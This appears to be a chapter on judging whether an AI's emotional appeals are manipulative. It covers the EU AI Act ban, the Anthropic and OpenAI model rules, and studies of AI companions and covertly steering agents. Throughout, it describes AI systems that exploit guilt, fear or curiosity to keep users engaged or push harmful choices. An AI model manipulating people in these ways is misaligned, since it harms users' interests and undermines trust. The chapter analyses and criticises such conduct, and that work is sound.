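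It may still be hard to say who is responsible. In another chapter of the volume, Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt consider systems that maximise the time people spend on a platform. They argue that the manipulation emerges from the whole arrangement, more as a collective action does, and that nobody can trace it to any one person's intentions. Omar's message may have come about in the same way. But the developer could have tested whether training on approval makes the model play on guilt, and could have included users who are easily hurt. Petra couldn't see the training, but she could have read what her coach writes to people who have lapsed, many of whom were already blaming themselves.

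The more people an appeal will reach, the more checking we should expect. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Tarsney responds to the worry that people could use language models to deceive and manipulate on an unprecedented scale. He argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against both than we ordinarily apply to people. Scale matters even if nobody means any harm, because an AI coach that has learned to scold can make ten thousand fathers feel guilty in a night, while Mike spent a weekend doing that to one daughter.

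Once Omar complains, Petra knows what her AI coach says to people who lapse. If she leaves it running because members who feel guilty renew, we again have a person's judgment to consult. She is using guilt she knows is excessive, so she acts manipulatively by Noggle's standard, as Ruth did when she kept quiet about the laboratory's second letter.

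## Judging an AI's emotional appeal under current rules and tests

If Petra offers her quit-smoking app in the European Union, regulators can check its coach against a legal ban on manipulative AI. Paragraph 1(a) of *Article 5* of the EU's AI Act covers AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, where materially distorting people's behaviour is "the objective, or the effect". The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The EU amended the Act in 2026, but *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, an unofficial guide that already covers the new rules on AI-generated abuse imagery, still describes the same conditions for manipulation.

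### What the EU ban requires

Two days after the prohibitions took effect, the Commission issued the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. They don't bind anyone, as Pingen (2025), in *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, points out, but regulators will probably start from them. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the guidelines list four conditions, all of which a system must meet before the ban applies:

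1. Someone puts the system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
3. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. It must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

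The word "or" in the third condition means that a system can meet it without anyone intending to distort behaviour. The Commission's original proposal covered only systems intended to change behaviour, but legislators deliberately broadened it. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the final text added systems that have that effect without the intent.

The word "purposefully" in the second condition seems to make intention matter again. It could mean that somebody must have picked the technique because it manipulates people, so a coach that learned to scold from members' ratings would escape the ban. Or it could describe a technique that works by getting round a person's judgment, whoever or whatever picked it. The Future of Privacy Forum takes the ban to apply even without an intention to manipulate, which favours the second reading. Under the first reading, "or the effect" would still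 add something, since a company might choose a manipulative technique to hold people's attention and end up distorting their spending. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle which reading is correct.

The Act's preamble supports a broad reading, with one limit. Under *Recital 29* (European Commission online edition), a company needn't have intended to cause significant harm. But the legislators warn against presuming an intention to distort behaviour when the distortion comes from factors outside the system that the company couldn't reasonably have foreseen or dealt with. That leaves some room for honest mistakes like the one Ruth made when her laboratory mixed up the samples.

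Omar's complaint would probably fail at the fourth condition. Petra's company uses the coach, scolding a man about his daughter is plausibly a manipulative technique, and he may have renewed only because he felt terrible. But the legislators had in mind sufficiently important effects on people's physical or psychological health or their finances. One sleepless night and a year's subscription are unlikely to qualify. If a depressed member stopped eating after weeks of such messages, that could qualify.

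None of the four conditions refers to whether an emotion fits. Suppose a campaign chatbot did what Leon did and frightened a town about a factory that really was leaking. A resident who switched to bottled water would have suffered no significant harm, so the cynicism of the chatbot's owners wouldn't by itself break this law. If the factory was clean and a family panicked and sold their house at a large loss, all four conditions might hold even if the owners sincerely believed in the leak, provided the chatbot used a manipulative or deceptive technique and didn't just give a plain but mistaken warning.

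Among the philosophers' definitions, Hanna's is closest to the ban. Both combine a certain kind of method with damage to the target's deliberation, but the ban also requires harm, and a person need not use the method intentionally. Accuracy appears in the European Commission's guidelines, which contrast manipulation with lawful persuasion. Such persuasion may appeal to people's emotions if it is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to decide.

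A regulator who finds that a chatbot hasn't broken Article 5 has learned very little about whether its appeals are manipulative in the ordinary sense, because the harm condition alone excludes most guilt trips from the ban.

### What developers ask of their models

The companies that train the models have their own rules, which apply to much smaller matters than the EU ban. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company wants its AI model, Claude, to behave. The document came out on 21 January 2026, and Anthropic also uses it in training.

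Anthropic's guidance on honesty lists legitimate ways for Claude to change people's beliefs and actions, including appealing to emotions "in ways that are accurate and relevant". Accuracy and relevance correspond closely to Noggle's two ideals for emotion. An appeal is accurate if things are as the emotion presents them, and relevant if it directs attention to what matters for the decision. When Jack and Jill were discussing the holidays, Jack's talk of lay-offs may have been accurate, but it wasn't relevant.

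An emotional appeal can mislead even if every statement in it is true, as when a hospital terrifies its patients with a true story about a widower. Requiring appeals to be "accurate" only in the sense that each statement is true would allow this. But Anthropic also wants Claude never to create a false impression through selective emphasis, deceptive framing or technically true statements. If Claude's choice of true facts leaves a reader ten times more frightened than she should be, Claude has broken that rule, provided it meant to give her that impression.

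Anthropic also asks Claude to be sincere, asserting only what it believes to be true and conveying neither more nor less confidence than it has. This rule resembles the influencer's standard because it depends on the speaker's own beliefs, which raises the question of whether a model has beliefs. Anthropic also wants Claude's uncertainty to follow evidence and sound reasoning, so a model that was sincerely sure of something on poor evidence would satisfy the first rule but not the second.

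So Claude is supposed to be both sincere and accurate, but if its information is wrong, a sincere appeal will be inaccurate. Anthropic discusses a similar problem with claims that users and operators make about themselves (an operator is a business that builds a product on Claude, as Petra might have done). It concludes that Claude behaves reasonably if it does its best with the information available, even if that information later turns out to be false. This is the evidence standard, and there is no obvious reason to judge Claude differently when the false information comes from a laboratory or a map.

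For manipulation itself, the document offers a test that a model could apply before sending a message. Anthropic calls it a red flag if Claude is influencing someone in a way that it wouldn't be comfortable telling them about, or that it expects would upset them if they found out. The test flags Iago but misses the husband who sincerely thinks his wife should feel guilty for going out, because he would happily explain his reasons. It also gives a false alarm when someone plans a surprise party by making a friend think everybody has forgotten her birthday, a kind of manipulation most people forgive.

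Whatever an operator instructs, Claude by default shouldn't psychologically manipulate users against their own interests, for example by creating false urgency or exploiting their emotions. The phrase "against their own interests" narrows the rule, much as Barnhill's condition about self-interest narrows her definition. A nurse who flirts with a patient until he takes his heart medicine wouldn't break the rule. If Claude did something similar, it would still have to follow the general rules on honesty.

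Omar asked for tough love, and Anthropic lets users ask for "extremely blunt, harsh feedback", for example if they want brutal honesty about their work. But Anthropic explains that such instructions from users and operators don't change the norms for judging Claude's behaviour, only which action is best in the circumstances. If the coach ran on Claude, it could tell Omar bluntly that a cigarette at a wedding makes the next one more likely, but it couldn't tell him that he had chosen a cigarette over his daughter, because that is untrue.

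OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the version published on 29 October 2026, which now centres on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), includes no separate test for emotional appeals, so a judge has to work out what the general values imply.

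Honesty, in OpenAI's sense, means being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is unsure of, which is a requirement of sincerity. Agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and a fear that fits usually does this better than one that doesn't. Care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected and doing work they can rely on. This value is close to the care standard, because a model that frightened a customer without looking up her circumstances would fall short of it even if everything it told her was true. Together the values probably require accuracy too, but only because people can't rely on inaccurate work.

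OpenAI's Model Spec of February 2025 also addressed motives, requiring models to avoid steering users in pursuit of an agenda. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that responses should serve the user's benefit, not revenue or time spent on the site. By that standard, the coach went wrong as soon as its training rewarded renewals, however much guilt Omar deserved. But an appeal can serve a company's revenue and still fit the situation, as an honest advertisement for smoke alarms does.

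Neither company claims that its models always follow these rules. Anthropic warns in its preface that Claude's behaviour might not match them, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports OpenAI saying that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new document much like the old one in philosophy and practice, and thinks many of its new examples have such obvious answers that they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This matters for emotional appeals because telling a model not to terrify people with invented dangers is much easier than telling it how frightened they should be of real ones.

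### How tests decide that an appeal is manipulative

To find out whether models behave as their developers hope, researchers have to label actual messages. They use four main criteria: the tactic in the message, the instructions the model received, the message's effect on people, and what people think of it. Most studies use more than one.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how apps that offer an artificial friend or partner respond when a user says goodbye. In 1,200 farewells across six popular apps, roughly two in five replies used at least one of six tactics to keep the user talking. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon or that the companion would suffer without them. Others hinted at something the user would miss, such as a new photograph, or described the companion physically holding the user back.

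These labels classify appeals by tactic and group together some that a philosopher would separate. Guilt about closing an app fits only if closing it wrongs somebody, so a reply that arouses such guilt when nobody is wronged is manipulative by the standard of actual fit. Curiosity about a photograph may fit, but arousing it draws attention away from the user's reason for leaving, which is a fault by Noggle's other ideal.

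The researchers then ran experiments with about 3,300 American adults, who chatted with an AI companion that used these tactics when they tried to leave. The tactics increased people's engagement after they said goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the increase, but enjoyment did not. So a label such as "guilt appeal" describes the message and not necessarily the feeling it produces. Someone who stays to tell the chatbot off may not feel guilty, and anger at being pestered may be the emotion that fits the situation.

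In the same research, people also judged the messages themselves and were more likely to find these farewells manipulative. Needy or coercive wording made users most likely to want to leave or complain. This method depends on what people notice. A companion that mentions a photograph at the right moment may keep someone talking as long as one that begs, without making them resentful or suspicious.

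A second way to label messages as manipulative is to instruct the model that writes them to manipulate. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour et al., 2025), 233 people discussed a decision with one of three AI agents. One agent tried to help them, another had a hidden aim and covertly steered them towards a harmful option, and a third did the same using explicit psychological strategies. Some decisions were financial, such as what to buy, and others were emotional, such as how to handle a conflict. The table shows how many people moved towards the harmful option.

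| Agent | Financial decisions | Emotional decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 35.8% | 12.8% |
| Manipulative | 62.3% | 42.3% |
| Manipulative, with explicit strategies | 59.6% | 41.5% |

Instructions work well as a label here because the researchers knew what they had told each agent to do and did not have to infer its aim. Comparing the agents shows that the instructions made a difference of about 27 percentage points in the financial decisions and 30 in the emotional ones. But over a third of the people who talked to the neutral agent about money also moved towards the harmful option, so if the researchers had gone by effect alone, they would have called the neutral agent manipulative in those conversations.

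Labelling answers by the instructions the model was given also misses manipulation that nobody asked for, such as the coach's remark about Omar's daughter. If a model is told to manipulate but gives a fair answer, that answer may still be labelled manipulative.

In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangers it monitors under its Frontier Safety Framework. In 2026 its researchers published *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, which reports studies with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India on questions of public policy, finance and health. The researchers measured the model's "propensity", or how often it uses manipulative tactics, both with and without an explicit instruction to do so. They separately measured its "efficacy", or whether it changes what people believe and do.

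The model produced manipulative messages when instructed to, and it could change participants' beliefs and behaviour. But how often it used the tactics didn't consistently predict how often it succeeded, and the results differed between subjects and countries. This is a good reason to report the two measurements separately. A company that counted only tactics might feel reassured about a model that rarely uses them but is very effective when it does, and if it counted only effects, it might worry about a model that changes people's minds by giving them good evidence.

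Neither measurement shows whether an emotion fits the situation. If the researchers' list of tactics includes appeals to fear, then a true and urgent warning about a wildfire counts towards propensity, and the people who leave their homes because of it count towards efficacy. Google DeepMind's explanation of the subject makes a distinction that the measurements leave out, between persuasion, which uses facts and evidence to help people make choices that serve their interests, and manipulation, which exploits their emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to get them to make harmful choices.

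| Label based on | Example | What it can't tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic in the message | a farewell that makes the user feel guilty | a fear that fits from one that doesn't; a sincere influencer from a cynical one |
| Instruction to the model | an agent with a hidden aim | a harmful reply from a harmless one that followed the same instruction |
| Effect on people | someone moves towards the harmful option | bad influence from an honest mistake or the person's own poor judgment |
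| People's opinion | users call the farewell manipulative | a message that misleads from one that is only rude |

Researchers could improve any of these methods by deciding in advance how strong an emotion the situation calls for. Sabour and colleagues did something like this when they designated one of the options as harmful. Setting the standard in advance is easier for purchases than for guilt or grief, and easiest where the danger has been quantified.

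### A flood warning in three versions

Ines owns a house near a river. The AI assistant on an insurer's website sends her a photograph of a kitchen full of brown water with the words "Homes like yours flood. Are you covered?" The fear she then feels would be fitting if her house had a 1 in 20 chance of flooding each year.

The chance of at least one flood over several years depends on the yearly chance. If that chance is p and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one flood in n years is

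1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Over thirty years, a yearly chance of 1 in 20 becomes a chance of 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, and a yearly chance of 1 in 500 becomes 1 − 0.998³⁰, or about 6%. Ines hopes to live in the house for thirty years, so a fair message could use either the yearly or the thirty-year figure. But, as with the surgeon's survival and death rates, one figure may frighten her more, and an assistant that always picked the more alarming one would be playing on her fear without giving her any more reason to be afraid.

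The flood risk also affects whether the policy is good value. Suppose a flood would cost her €40,000 and the policy costs €600 a year. If the yearly risk is 1 in 20, her average loss is €2,000 a year, so the policy is a bargain. If the risk is 1 in 500, her average loss is €80 a year. She might still reasonably buy the policy for peace of mind, but she should know that she is paying more than seven times the expected loss.

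The insurer's assistant has access to a flood map. In version A, the map puts the chance that Ines's house will flood at 1 in 20, but the true chance is 1 in 500. In version B, the map puts the chance at 1 in 500 and the assistant frightens her anyway, but the true chance is 1 in 20. In version C, the assistant doesn't consult the map and sends every customer the same message.

| | A: the map overstates the risk | B: the map understates the risk | C: nobody checks |
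|---|---|---|---|
| Influencer's standard | not manipulative | manipulative | no verdict on a particular owner |
| Evidence standard | not manipulative | manipulative | manipulative towards owners whose map shows a low risk |
| Standard of actual fit | manipulative | not manipulative | manipulative towards owners whose true risk is low |
| Care standard | not manipulative, if it passes on the map's figure | manipulative | manipulative towards everyone |
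| Who answers | the insurer for putting it right, and the map's publisher for the error | the insurer, and whoever trained the assistant to ignore the map | the insurer, which chose not to require a check |

**Version A.** The influencer's standard depends on what the assistant believes, so a judge would have to treat its stable answer to neutral questions about the house as its belief. The assistant passes if it answers "1 in 20" and thinks the fear suits that risk. It also passes the evidence standard, unless a corrected map was easy to find. The care standard depends on what Ines saw. If the assistant sent her the map's figure with the photograph, she had good grounds for her fear and could ask a neighbour or a surveyor about the figure. If it sent only the photograph, she had to trust that somebody had checked the risk.

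The message is manipulative by the standard of actual fit, because Ines's fear is far too great for a risk of 1 in 500. Few people would accuse the insurer of manipulation, but that verdict is still useful to Ines, who may be wasting several hundred euros a year. When the insurer learns of the error, it should tell her and offer to cancel the policy. If it keeps quiet, it does what Ruth did when she ignored the laboratory's second letter.

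If Ines's kitchen floods in the second year of version A, she'll be glad of the policy, but the flood won't show that the message was right. Her house was still unlikely to flood, and the fitting level of fear was one suited to a 1 in 500 chance.

**Version B.** The assistant "thinks" there is little to fear but frightens Ines anyway, and her fear happens to fit the real risk. The appeal fails every standard except actual fit, and it passes that one only if we ignore her reason for being afraid. She believes the insurer had some reason to warn her about her house. If someone told her that the insurer's own map showed 1 in 500, she would probably stop worrying, even though she has a 79% chance of a flood by the time she is old.

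As with Leon and the factory, punishing the insurer mustn't leave Ines thinking she is safe. Somebody also has to check the map against the river, or it won't be corrected.

In **Version C**, the assistant sends its message to 1,000 owners, of whom 50 face a 1 in 20 chance and 950 a 1 in 500 chance. By the standard of actual fit, the message manipulates only the 950, because the fear fits the risk to the other 50. The influencer's standard doesn't settle whether the message manipulates Ines, because the assistant has no view about her house. It might settle whether the mailing as a whole is manipulative, if the assistant would agree when asked that most homes in the region are safe and that the photograph will frighten their owners too much.

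Over thirty years, about 39 of the 50 high-risk houses will flood, and so will about 55 of the other 950. If the insurer collected thank-you letters from flooded customers, more than half would come from people whose fear didn't fit their risk. Even a small risk produces some floods across enough houses, so the letters wouldn't prove that the mailing was justified, though they would seem to.

Version C most clearly fails the care standard, since checking an address takes almost no effort. Anthropic's advice to Claude leads to the same conclusion. Anthropic asks Claude to imagine 1,000 people sending the same request and to treat its response as a policy towards all of them. Showing every owner the same photograph isn't a sensible policy when the assistant could look up each house. For borderline addresses, it could give owners the figure and let them decide.

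### Applying the rules and the tests to the flood warning

The EU ban probably would not apply to any of the three versions. In version A, the error comes from a public map that the insurer had no reason to doubt, the sort of outside factor the preamble treats leniently. In version B, the policy is good for Ines, so nothing she did caused significant harm. Version C is the most open to challenge, because overpaying by €520 a year comes to €15,600 over thirty years. Even so, a regulator would have to show that the photograph was a manipulative or deceptive technique and that it appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision.

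Anthropic's red flag works better on these cases. In version A, the assistant could comfortably tell Ines what the map showed. In version B it would have to admit that its map showed almost no danger, and in version C that everyone got the same warning. Many customers would be annoyed to hear either. OpenAI's values lead to the same conclusions, since a model that conceals what its map shows isn't truthful about what it knows, and people can't rely on the work of a model that never checks it.

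The tests do worse than the rules at telling the three versions apart. The message is the same in all three, so people who judge it by its tactic or by how it makes them feel will label all three alike. A researcher who measures the effect will find the same fear and the same purchase each time. If the insurer told the assistant only to sell flood cover, a label based on instructions won't distinguish them either.

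A test can tell the versions apart if it changes only the map. The researcher gives the assistant 400 addresses, half mapped at a flood risk of 1 in 20 and half at 1 in 500, then repeats the test with the figures swapped. If the assistant sends the frightening photograph to 190 of the high-risk addresses and 12 of the low-risk ones, and its choices follow the figures when they are swapped, it is using the map. If it sends the photograph to 190 high-risk and 188 low-risk addresses, it is behaving as in version C, even if its records show that it opened the map every time. To find out whether readers end up with the right amount of fear, the researcher also has to ask them how likely they think a flood is and compare their answers with the figures.

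That test would still miss version A, because an assistant that follows its map faithfully will pass whether or not the map is right. Someone also has to compare the map with actual floods. But a check on outcomes alone would miss version B, because the owners the assistant frightened really were at risk.

### Who answers for the message

The insurer is the obvious party to answer for version C, because it chose to use the assistant and can require it to look up each address. Version B needs more investigation. The insurer may have told the assistant to frighten everyone, or someone may have trained it on sales figures until it learned to ignore the map. If the developer did that training, it shares the blame. Ines can complain to the insurer without knowing which happened.

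European rules put duties on both the developer of an AI system and the company that uses it. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 24* summarises what the Commission expects from developers under the manipulation ban and the other prohibitions. Developers should build in safeguards, exclude prohibited uses in their contracts, give the companies that use their systems appropriate information, and establish the necessary human oversight. But they only have to take measures that are feasible and proportionate, and a developer whose model serves thousands of businesses may not see what each one does with it.

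Developers can also impose duties by contract. According to Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal*, Anthropic's usage policy requires that a qualified person be able to review any recommendation Claude makes that affects someone's health or finances, and that the person affected know an AI was involved. These duties are older than the revised policy that took effect on 12 November 2026. If the insurer's assistant ran on Claude and recommended a policy to Ines, someone at the insurer would have to be able to check the recommendation.

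The check's usefulness depends on what that reviewer sees. Someone who reads only the message to Ines can't tell version A from version B, because both use the same photograph and words. A reviewer who also saw the map's figure would catch version B immediately. To notice version C, they would also need to see the messages sent to other addresses.
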